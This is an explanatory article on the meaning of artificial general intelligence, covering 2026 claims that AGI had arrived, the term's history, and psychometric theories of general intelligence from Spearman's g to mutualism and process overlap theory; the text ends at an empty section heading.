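# General intelligence and the meaning of AGI

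## What the terms mean and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with general intelligence, usually defined as at or above the human level. General intelligence is the supposed capacity to perform or learn well across a wide range of tasks. Writers distinguish AGI from narrow AI, such as a chess program or a spam filter, which can handle only one kind of problem, and from superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in nearly all domains of interest. Several companies have made AGI their stated goal. There is no generally accepted definition of AGI, largely because there is no generally accepted definition of intelligence.

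In September 2026 two executives announced that AGI existed. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview about it, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, followed with "AGI has arrived." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) observed that neither statement came with a particular definition, test or threshold of evidence. Brockman left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. The Hindustan Times reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch. Huang had also declared AGI achieved earlier in the year, when he had in mind an AI agent that creates an app which goes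 briefly viral, is worth a billion dollars and then dies away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, as R&D World reported in *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Someone who reserves the term for a machine that could build Nvidia would conclude that AGI had not arrived, even while agreeing with Huang about what these agents can do. Further testing of Astra will not settle this part of the disagreement, because it is about what the term means.

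### History of the term

Researchers were trying to build general problem-solving programs before the term AGI existed. In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. It used means-ends analysis, comparing the current state of a problem with the goal, picking out a difference between them, and searching a table for an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If the operation could not yet be applied, the program set a smaller goal of making it applicable and repeated the procedure. It could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The method was general, but it depended on the programmers' understanding of each new kind of problem, because they first had to write down the possible states, the operations and the table that matched operations to differences.

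Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation. By the early 1970s it was clear that they had badly underestimated the difficulty, and funding agencies began to press for applied work. Much of the money in the 1980s went to expert systems, programs built from rules that engineers collected from specialists in a single field. When confidence collapsed again at the end of the decade, most researchers turned to separate problems where they could show results, such as speech recognition, and many avoided the phrase "human-level" because they feared seeming unrealistic. The narrow approach had successes such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in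 1997 but could play no other game.

That same year, Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He was writing about fully automated military production and operations, and used the term for machines that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in more or less any industrial or military operation. Few people noticed the term, but it resurfaced around 2002, apparently independently, when the computer scientist Shane Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel as the title for a book Goertzel was editing.

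Goertzel and his colleagues wanted a name for the goal of building real thinking machines, which most of the field found embarrassing. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Goertzel told Musser that people in the 1990s "thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about it. A 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, led to an annual conference from 2008, and a journal began in 2009. Goertzel chairs the AGI Society, which runs both, so its judgments of newer uses of the term come from the people who popularised the older one. They used "general" to distinguish their goal from chess programs and expert systems, not to mean "as good as a human". They expected machines to pass the human level in time, and Goertzel calls that level "an arbitrary point".

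Companies then adopted the term. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with general intelligence as its aim. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a phrase that *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes as the company's long-sought goal. The name of a research direction had come to mean a goal to be reached. For some years it also had a contractual role, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included terms that depended on the arrival of AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the Astra briefing in which Brockman said that the term no longer had this role and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's wording has also varied. Constantin gives the company's definition as systems generally smarter than humans, with no mention of work.

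### Tasks, agents and language models

Definitions of AGI use a few technical terms. A task is a piece of work with some way of telling success from failure, such as translating a sentence or proving a theorem. An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is what it observes and acts on, such as a chessboard, a web browser, or a kitchen. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so researchers can compare systems.

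The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 uses all of these. It places an agent in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and the agent must work out the rules, find the goal and reach it. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that human testers solve essentially all of the environments. The same model, Astra, scored 99.9 per cent on a set-up that let it keep its reasoning between moves and 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up, which removed that reasoning after every move. A benchmark score therefore applies to a model together with the software around it, a point that headlines about a single number tend to leave out.

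A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) by adjusting the parameters over enormous quantities of text until its predictions improve. They usually then train it to follow instructions and complete long tasks, and they may connect it to software that lets it operate a browser or run programs. The model and software together are called an agent. GPT-6 Astra is a language model extended in these ways.

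Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that predicting words is a special task that can produce general abilities, because predicting everything people write requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. For example, knowing how ice behaves helps a system continue a sentence about an ice cube in hot tea. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to a much broader capacity. Musser counters that patients who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language is a distinct faculty in humans. Agüera y Arcas replies that linguistic and reasoning abilities are not so cleanly separated in language models. If he is right, evidence about how human abilities divide up may be a poor guide to how a language model's abilities do.

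### How well and how widely

Claims about machine intelligence conflate how well a system performs with how wide a range of tasks it can perform at all. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but does nothing else. Musser contrasts it with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general, in that they would attempt almost any kind of request.

Much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived comes from treating breadth and level of ability as one scale. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. That is a claim about breadth, while critics who reply that those models made elementary mistakes are talking about level, so both can be right. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI"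 mean what he would call superintelligence. Under that definition, a weak but broad system does not count as AGI, so the date of AGI shifts by years even though the evidence is the same.

Breadth and level are both harder to measure than the calculator example suggests. Breadth depends on how much the tasks differ from one another, not on how many problems a system can solve. A calculator can add trillions of different pairs of numbers, and nobody considers it broad. Somebody also has to decide which differences count. Chess and Go may look like two versions of the same search problem to a programmer, even though a player could spend a lifetime studying either one. Level has to be judged against someone, such as the average adult, the trained professional or the best person alive. These standards are very different, and a system can meet one and fail the next.

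A broad system's ability also varies from task to task. The same language model may solve a hard mathematics problem and fail at one that looks trivial, which researchers call jaggedness. Some months before Astra's release, Brockman put progress towards AGI at 70 to 80 per cent and said he thought AGI was "still going to be jagged". By his standard, as R&D World quoted it, even the system's worst performance should be good enough for almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer. A system would meet a definition based on average performance sooner, since great strength in one area could make up for failure in another.

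### Doing or learning, and over what range

One of the two questions on which most definitions differ is whether a system must do tasks or learn them. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but engineers trained one on millions of games, while the other started from the rules and practised for an afternoon. The programs are equals if intelligence is what a system can do, but the second is far ahead if intelligence is the ability to learn. A match between them would not reveal this difference, because it depends on what each program started with and how much practice it needed. A human infant can learn but fails almost every test of existing skills, while a machine with a vast store of ready-made skills might pass them all and then be helpless when circumstances change.

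OpenAI's charter defines AGI by how well systems perform at work compared with people. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, uses learning as his criterion when he denies that today's machines qualify. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less, but would still learn and reason much better.

The difference narrows when the tasks include unfamiliar ones. Nobody can prepare a system for a problem that nobody has foreseen, so solving one requires some learning on the spot. Most jobs involve such problems, so a criterion that mentions only work may still require a good deal of learning, depending on the work. Language models complicate the matter because their parameters normally stay fixed during use, yet they can pick up an invented notation from a few examples in a conversation. They lose the notation when the conversation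 ends unless other software stores it. People disagree about whether this counts as learning or only as the use of what the model acquired in training.

The second disagreement is over which tasks belong to the range. The widest answer is all computable tasks, meaning every problem that some computer program could set and score. Legg and Marcus Hutter built their measure of intelligence over a range of this kind. Such a range isn't limited by human interests, so it includes many tasks that no person would care about, such as guessing the next digit in the output of an arbitrary program. A narrower answer includes only important tasks, such as those people pay for. This requires deciding who the tasks must be important to, and a list based on wages would include writing advertising copy but leave out raising one's own children. Others restrict the range to what humans can do, which only partly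 overlaps with what is important. Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence is very important but beyond any unaided person, while most people can recognise a friend by her walk, though little depends on it.

The choice of range decides how humans themselves come out. Measured over the tasks that humans can do, human intelligence is general almost by construction. Over all computable tasks it may look like a specialist's talent, shaped by the problems that our ancestors happened to face. Six views of general intelligence have come out of these choices and out of the older study of human abilities:

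- Many psychologists regard intelligence as one general ability, which they infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others.
- Other psychologists accept those correlations but explain them by many distinct abilities that overlap or strengthen one another, with no single ability behind them all.
- For Legg and Hutter, intelligence is success at reaching goals across many environments.
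- François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the first ARC benchmark, identifies it with efficiency in learning new skills, so that a system which needs less prior knowledge and less practice to gain the same skill is the more intelligent.
- AI companies and forecasters mostly use a human yardstick, on which AGI is a system that matches human abilities or can do human work.
- Some critics deny that any intelligence is general, the human kind included, because the assumptions that make a learner good at some problems make it bad at others.

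## Intelligence as one general ability: the evidence from human tests

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The case for one general ability starts from this pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold and measure with correlations. A correlation is a number between -1 and 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 when they show no such tendency, and negative when high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. In a positive manifold, all or almost all of the correlations between tests are above zero.

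The English psychologist Charles Spearman was the first to describe the pattern of positive correlations between different abilities, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). At a preparatory school, he recorded boys' ranks in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. All fifteen correlations among these six measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 between music and pitch to 0.83 between classics and French. Music correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with pitch.

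Spearman also noticed that measurement error makes a correlation look smaller than it is. To correct for this, he divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a measure's reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing. He applied this to 24 village children, comparing other people's judgments of their intelligence with their ability to tell apart tones, shades and weights. The corrected correlation was about 1, and he concluded that the element common to the judgments of intelligence was the same as the element common to the senses. The sample was too small to support so exact a claim, and one of his estimates was slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. He described the common element as a fundamental function "(or group of Functions)" and declined to discuss its nature. Psychologists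 now call it g.

The positive manifold has held up much better than Spearman's exact figures. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations were positive and large. The biggest check outside the West, *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* by Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham (2019), reanalysed test scores that other researchers had collected in non-industrialised countries. They reasoned that if g were a product of Western culture, it would be least likely to appear there. Warne's article *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), on the website of the test seller RIOT IQ, gives the totals as 97 datasets and 50,103 people. A single general factor appeared in 71 of the datasets in the first round of analysis and in another 23 after a second round. In an earlier analysis from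 the same project, the first factor accounted for an average of 45.8 per cent of the differences in scores, which is about what one would see if every pair of tests correlated at 0.4 or a little more.

### How a factor comes out of the correlations

Factor analysis is a method for explaining a table of correlations by a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. In the simplest version, each person's score on a test is the sum of two parts:

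score on test *i* = (loading of test *i*) × g + a part specific to test *i*

A test's loading is its correlation with g. The specific part covers any skill that only that test requires, along with luck and measurement error. If two tests share only g, their correlation must equal the product of their loadings. For example, four such tests, A, B, C and D, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, should correlate as follows.

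| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| B | | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| C | | | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |

A researcher has to work in the other direction, because she can see the correlations but not the loadings. To find A's loading, she multiplies A's correlations with B and C, then divides by the correlation between B and C. The result, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, is the square of the loading, so the loading is 0.8. Dividing A's correlation with B, 0.56, by 0.8 gives a loading of 0.7 for B, and she can find the other loadings the same way. Real correlations contain chance errors, so different pairs give slightly different answers, and a computer looks for the loadings that reproduce the whole table most closely.

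The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance (the spread of its scores) that g accounts for. In these four tests the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent, an average of 43.5 per cent. So g explains every correlation among the tests but less than half of their variance. Real tests also differ widely in their loadings. Spearman put the correlation with general intelligence at 0.99 for classics but only 0.44 for telling weights apart, so g accounted for 19 per cent of the differences in how well people told weights apart.

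Spearman's followers used the tetrad check to test whether a single factor is enough. They split four tests into two pairs, multiplied the two pairs' correlations, and compared the result with the other ways of pairing the tests. In the example, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168, because each is the product of the same four loadings. Correlations can fail the check if two tests share something besides g. If A and B were both vocabulary tests, they would also share knowledge of words, and might correlate at 0.70 instead of 0.56. The first product would then be 0.21, while the others would stay at 0.168. Spearman's four school subjects give products of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is close to what one factor predicts, though not exact.

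### Broad abilities under g

Large batteries of tests regularly fail the check, because tests with similar content correlate more strongly than g alone can explain. Spearman saw this in his own data. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, the element common to the Latin pair overlapped with the element common to the French pair by only 74 per cent. He treated such cases as exceptions, confined to very similar activities. Later psychologists found that they were common and replaced his single factor with a hierarchy of factors.

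The American psychologist John Carroll did the most to establish the hierarchy. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), he reanalysed more than 460 datasets, repeating the factor analysis at successive levels. Tests of similar skills first yield narrow abilities, such as memory span or skill at rotating shapes in the mind. These correlate with one another, so a further analysis gives a handful of broad abilities, among them reasoning, acquired knowledge, memory, visual processing and speed. The broad abilities also correlate, and the last analysis gives g. Carroll's scheme was combined with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which Kuncel, Bazian and Hazboun describe as a hierarchy that runs from a single construct down to highly specific abilities. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reported wide consensus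 on a hierarchy with g at the top, although Horn never accepted the top level. Some researchers now use the CHC model's list of abilities as a standard for AGI.

Cattell and Horn distinguished fluid from crystallised ability. Fluid ability is reasoning about new problems, such as finding the rule behind an unfamiliar series of shapes. Crystallised ability is the use of acquired knowledge, such as the meanings of words. Cattell proposed that people develop crystallised ability by investing their fluid ability in learning. Fluid ability starts to decline much earlier in adulthood than crystallised ability, as the theory predicted. But the theory also implied that genes should influence fluid ability more than crystallised ability, and Johnson and Bouchard (2005) point out that studies have repeatedly contradicted this, as Horn himself acknowledged.

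Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) explain in *More Than “Just 1 g”?* that fluid reasoning is the broad ability closest to g, but the individual tests with the highest g loadings are often tests of crystallised ability, such as vocabulary. A vocabulary test involves almost no reasoning while someone is taking it, but the person had to work out the meanings of thousands of words from context over many years. On Cattell's account, the score would reflect that earlier reasoning.

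### Whether g is more than arithmetic

Any table of positive correlations must mathematically have a first factor on which every test loads positively, so finding a general factor in a set of tests only restates the positive manifold. Horn argued that each battery's g was a hodgepodge of whatever abilities its makers had chosen to include. If he was right, different batteries should produce different general factors.

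*Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) tested whether different batteries of mental tests yield the same general factor, g. The sample was 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart or the twins' relatives and spouses. Each person took three batteries, 42 tests in all, over a week. One battery emphasised verbal knowledge and inductive reasoning, and another emphasised non-verbal patterns. The third was the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test in which people mostly answer in their own words or arrange objects by hand. No task appeared in the same form in more than one battery. The researchers built a separate hierarchy of factors for each battery, with its own g at the top, and estimated the correlations among the three g factors at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated the result with five batteries.

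This is stronger evidence than some earlier work, in which researchers extracted g from a single battery by several methods and found that the versions correlated almost perfectly. Johnson and colleagues noted that a theorem from 1938 makes this nearly inevitable, because weighted sums of the same positively correlated scores are almost identical when all the weights are positive. Using different tests for each g avoids this problem. The study's figures are for factors estimated with measurement error removed, and a person's actual scores on two batteries would agree less well. The result also depends on each battery being broad. Carroll accepted that a general factor partly reflects the tests that go into it, and three batteries designed to cover a wide range of abilities are more likely to agree than narrower ones.

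Johnson and colleagues suggested that g accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability. In their data, the tests' loadings on g ranged from 0.31 for tracing a path through a grid of dots to 0.85 for working out relationships in a family tree. They found that much of the remaining variability was stable and measurable, so two people with the same g can have very different strengths.

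Defenders of g treat its consistency across test batteries as their main evidence. Arthur Jensen, its best-known advocate in the late twentieth century, argued that the surface content of a test hardly matters as long as the battery is large and varied. A word test and a block puzzle can both measure g, just as mercury and alcohol thermometers both measure temperature. Linda Gottfredson, in *Why g matters* (1997), described g as the ability to deal with complexity. She argued that it is useful nearly everywhere because working out a bus timetable, following a doctor's instructions and learning a new job all require that ability. Her claim implies that test scores should predict how people do outside the testing room.

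### Predicting school and work

Intelligence tests clearly predict achievement at school. Ian Deary and colleagues, in *Intelligence and educational achievement* (2007), followed more than 70,000 English children from the age of 11, when they took a set of reasoning tests, to their national examinations at 16. The general factor in the tests correlated at 0.81 with a general factor in the examination results. That figure is an estimate with measurement error removed, so the correlation between the children's actual scores is lower. The tests and the examinations also have much in common, including the need to read and concentrate at a desk. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* treats both intelligence tests and school examinations as measures of acquired knowledge and skill, which makes a strong correlation between them less surprising.

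Psychologists disagree about how strongly cognitive ability predicts job performance. For more than twenty years, those who study hiring quoted a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. The studies behind it used an aptitude battery that the US Employment Service had given to workers in hundreds of jobs. The observed correlation for jobs of medium complexity was only 0.28, and two corrections raised it to 0.51. The first was for unreliable measures of performance. Most of the studies used supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors often rate the same worker differently. Hunter assumed that the ratings had a reliability of 0.60 and applied a version of Spearman's correction, which gave 0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36. He then corrected for restriction of range. If an employer hires only high scorers, the staff all have similar scores, and the test predicts performance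 less well among them than it would among all the applicants. This correction raised the figure by 42 per cent, from 0.36 to 0.51.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, rejected the second correction. The employers in these studies had hired people by some method other than the test, such as an interview, which narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that interview results correlate with them. Sackett and colleagues found no hiring method that correlated with ability at much more than 0.50, and at that level the spread of scores shrinks by 10 per cent or less unless the employer turns away more than nine applicants in ten. Hunter's correction assumed that scores were one and a half times as spread out among applicants as among workers, which would require the original hiring method to correlate with the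 test at 0.80 or more. Without the correction, the estimate fell from 0.51 to 0.36. It fell to 0.31 when Sackett and colleagues also included jobs of every level of complexity, a newer set of the American studies and two reviews of European ones.

The objectors included Oh, Le and Roth (2023), as well as Cucina and Hayes, who argued in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* that such a low figure leads to paradoxes. The most direct objection is that Hunter had measured the restriction rather than assuming it. The test manual listed the spread of scores in each group of workers, and he compared these with the spread in the whole working population. Sackett and colleagues doubt that the whole workforce is a fair stand-in for the people who apply for a particular job. Their critics cite evidence that applicants' scores are on average only about 10 per cent less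 spread out than the population's. If so, the narrow spread among workers is real, and hiring alone seems unable to explain it. People also drift into jobs that suit them and leave those that don't, which would narrow the range without any employer looking at a test score. The dispute was still going on when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

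*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found a still lower correlation. It was 0.16 as observed and 0.22 after corrections, though critics raise the same complaint about range. The square of the correlation is the share of the differences in performance that ability accounts for, so the three estimates of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.22 correspond to about 26, 10 and 5 per cent. Even a weak predictor is useful to an employer who hires thousands of people, but the lower estimates weaken Gottfredson's view of g as the main thing that separates good workers from bad ones. Sackett and colleagues ranked structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, above ability tests.

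Successful prediction also does not show what g is. A total score on many separate abilities would predict school and job performance too, if schools and jobs required those abilities. This is one reason some psychologists accept all of these correlations but deny that a single ability underlies them.

### Differences between people

Factor analysis works on differences between people, so g describes how people differ. It does not by itself show that a single mechanism exists inside any one person. If someone takes forty tests once each, her scores alone cannot show how the tests correlate. Her position on g has meaning only relative to other people who took the tests.

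A pattern across people can even be the opposite of the pattern within each person. Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, yet any given typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. A general factor across a population is likewise compatible with many ways of organizing an individual mind. Jensen accepted this, and in *The g Factor* (1998) he treated g as a source of differences between individuals, not as a mental operation like memory or perception. The biological evidence fits either a single cause or many. Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, notes that g correlates with brain size, the condition of the brain's white matter and genetic markers. Each of these could contribute a little to performance on many tests without being a general ability.

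For the same reason, factor analysis cannot detect an ability that everybody shares. Nearly all adults can follow a conversation, recognise a face and find their way around a kitchen. These abilities make up much of what humans can do, but they add almost nothing to g because people hardly differ in them. A species whose members were identical could have a very broad intelligence and no g at all. The "general" in "general factor" therefore refers to what differences on many tests have in common, while in "artificial general intelligence" it refers to breadth.

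Applying g to something other than humans therefore requires a population whose members differ. Researchers have studied such populations in other animals, and Fradera reports that a general factor seems to explain differences in mental performance in mammals from primates to mice. These studies compare mice with other mice, so they don't put mice and people on the same scale. A single AI system has no g in this sense, though a large collection of different systems might.

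Members of the population must also take comparable tests under the same conditions, and their scores must vary. Calculators all get full marks in arithmetic, for example, so their arithmetic scores cannot correlate with their scores on anything else.

The hardest condition to meet is that a score has the same meaning for every member. Vocabulary is a good measure of g in humans because people who grow up hearing much the same language still learn different numbers of words from it. Its loading was above 0.8 in all three of the batteries that Johnson and colleagues used. But if someone had memorised the answer sheet, her high score would not be evidence of her reasoning ability. Spearman found a milder form of this problem among students at Columbia University, whose results showed his orderly pattern of correlations only to a limited extent. He attributed this to students concentrating on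 the subjects they have chosen, and wrote that to find the natural correlations, one must go where pupils meet "on relatively equal terms". A computer program with a dictionary in its memory can score perfectly on a vocabulary test, but the high loading found in humans gives no reason to expect that the program will do well on anything else.

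## Intelligence as many abilities that happen to correlate

Spearman's early critics looked for mental abilities that did not correlate with one another. Later critics have mostly accepted the correlations and tried to explain them without a general ability. Tests may draw on overlapping sets of small components, abilities may help one another grow, or many tests may depend on a few processes that limit performance. In each case, factor analysis would produce g even though no single ability caused the correlations.

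### Theories of separate abilities

In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary mental abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial ability, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. His version of factor analysis spread what the tests had in common over several factors, whereas Spearman's put as much as possible into one. Thurstone at first treated the seven abilities as independent. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) explains that this view could not be maintained, because the abilities correlated and those correlations again produced a general factor. The abilities remained as a layer below g, much like the broad abilities of the CHC model.

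Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences (1983) relied less on test scores and more on evidence from brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare others, and from prodigies and savants who excel in a single field. He lists eight intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal, intrapersonal and naturalistic (skill at recognising and classifying living things), which he added later. Visser, Ashton and Vernon tested the theory in *Beyond g* (2006). They gave 200 adults two tests for each intelligence and again found a large general factor. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests loaded substantially on it, while the musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests loaded less. Gardner objected that many of the tests relied on language and logic even when they were meant to measure something else. That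 could inflate the correlations, but his theory has no agreed set of tests that avoids the problem. The weaker loadings partly support him, though critics reply that dancing well is a talent rather than a kind of intelligence.

Robert Sternberg distinguished analytical, creative and practical intelligence, and argued that ordinary tests measure only the first. In his Rainbow Project (2006), adding tests of all three to school grades and the SAT admissions test improved predictions of American students' college grades. Nathan Brody's 2003 reanalysis of earlier data from Sternberg's test had found that the three scores correlated with one another and with g. These results are compatible, because a test can improve a prediction by measuring some of the variability that g doesn't account for, without measuring an independent ability.

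### Thomson's sampling model

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson accepted Spearman's correlations and showed, at first with dice, that they could come from a mind with no general factor. Suppose that a mind contains 100 independent elements, which Thomson called bonds. People differ in the strength of each one, and being strong in one says nothing about the others. Each test draws 50 of the 100 at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths. Two tests will then share 25 elements on average. If all the elements vary equally, the correlation between the tests is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they use:

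25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5

Tests can also draw different numbers of elements. The four tests in the earlier example of factor analysis, whose loadings on g were 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, could instead be drawing 64, 49, 36 and 25 elements out of 100. The first two would share about 31 elements on average and correlate at 31.36 / √(64 × 49) = 0.56, as before. All the other correlations would also be the same, so the tests would pass Spearman's tetrad check. With only 100 elements, the actual overlaps would vary around these averages, but with many thousands they would hardly vary.

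The factor that a researcher extracts from such scores corresponds to the sum of all the elements, although no test uses all of them and no element has to be used in every test. If each of eleven tests draws half the pool at random, the chance that a given element is in all eleven is 1 in 2,048.

Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, replies that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without. Any bond can contribute to any test, so each bond is already a small piece of general ability. The model also takes as given that some tests draw on more of the mind than others, which chance alone doesn't explain. Thomson had an answer to the first point, writing that his claim was not just that g is composite, but that the causes behind it are "an inextricable tangle". This is a real difference from Spearman, who hoped to identify what g was.

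Jensen and Hans Eysenck, another leading defender of g, objected that if a test's loading depends on how much of the mind it uses, narrow tests should have low loadings, yet some have high ones. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards look like almost the same task but correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. A supporter of Thomson can reply that a test's appearance is a poor guide to which elements it uses. But Thomson never specified the elements, so it is hard to see what result would count against his theory.

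### Mutualism

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), introduce their alternative with lakes. Lakes with cleaner water might also have more kinds of plants and fish, and a factor analysis would then produce a general factor of lake quality. Ecologists would not have to conclude that good lakes contain more of some single ingredient, because the parts of an ecosystem can sustain one another. Abilities may do the same as a child develops. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make more efficient use of memory. The researchers call this mutualism, and describe the growth of each ability with an equation borrowed from population biology:

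dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, and the left-hand side is how fast it is changing. The first term on the right is growth without help, which proceeds at a speed set by aᵢ and levels off at a limit Kᵢ. The second term adds the help from every other ability *j*, with Mᵢⱼ as the strength of that help. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so the final level is the ability's own limit plus a contribution from each of the others.

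If vocabulary and reasoning are the only two abilities, and each strengthens the other by a factor of 0.25, a person whose limits are 8 for vocabulary and 4 for reasoning ends up at 9.6 and 6.4. A person with the same reasoning limit but a vocabulary limit of 12 ends up at about 13.9 and 7.5. The second person reasons better only because of a larger vocabulary. If the two limits are unrelated and equally variable across a population, the final abilities will correlate at 0.47.

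Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, drawing the limits independently and setting every Mᵢⱼ to 0.05. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. In another simulation they removed the mutual help and gave each person limits that already correlated at 0.5, as a real g would produce. The correlations and the factor looked much the same. The model can also produce the hierarchy that psychologists find in real data. When abilities helped others in their own group more than those outside it, factor analysis gave four group factors with a general factor above them.

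The two explanations still differ about individuals. On a g theory, people with the same g have it for the same underlying reason, whereas under mutualism one person may have reached a high overall level through unusually good memory and another through language. Mutualism could also explain why test scores in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at 18: the abilities have not yet had time to influence one another. However, the researchers chose how strongly the abilities help one another to illustrate the mechanism, and did not estimate it from real children.

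### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway took up Thomson's idea of overlapping components and specified which ones matter most. They argue that most tests require executive processes, the mental operations that keep attention on a goal, hold instructions in mind and suppress distractions. Each test also requires processes specific to its content, such as verbal or spatial ones. No single executive process has to be involved in every test.

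Thomson added the elements together, so strength in one could make up for weakness in another. In process overlap theory this is possible only within a domain, such as the verbal or the executive. To solve an item, a person has to succeed in every domain it involves, so the probability of a correct answer is a product:

P(correct) = P(executive demands met) × P(verbal demands met)

Suppose two people have chances of 0.9 and 0.5 of meeting the verbal demands of a test item. If both have a 0.95 chance of meeting its executive demands, their chances of solving it are about 0.86 and 0.48. If both have only a 0.3 chance of meeting the executive demands, their chances of solving it fall to 0.27 and 0.15, and the difference in verbal skill matters much less. Weak executive processes are therefore a bottleneck that limits performance on tests of every kind, which makes the tests correlate.

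The theory explains why correlations between tests tend to be lower among people of higher ability, a pattern that Kovacs and Conway (2019) call ability differentiation. People with strong executive processes rarely fail test items because of those processes, so their scores depend more on their particular talents. The theory also fits experiments by John Duncan in which people had to watch one of two streams of letters and digits and switch streams when a cue appeared. Nearly everyone who scored well below average on a test of fluid reasoning ignored the cue, and hardly anyone who scored above average did. Those who ignored it could still repeat the instruction afterwards, and they performed normally once the experimenters pointed out their errors.

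A different experiment directly tested whether executive processes are involved. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that people solved fewer hard reasoning puzzles when a second task occupied their executive attention, but not when it occupied only their verbal or visual memory. The article also reports that tasks requiring people to combine several pieces of information predict fluid reasoning much better than standard tests of executive control do, so Kovacs and Conway may have picked the wrong processes. Their theory doesn't specify exactly which processes are responsible.

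In her reply, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016), Gottfredson doubted that process overlap theory was a rival to g theory. If the same few processes limit performance on almost every test, they do much of what she and others expected g to do. The disagreement is then partly about whether a group of processes should be called a single ability.

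### Evidence beyond the correlations

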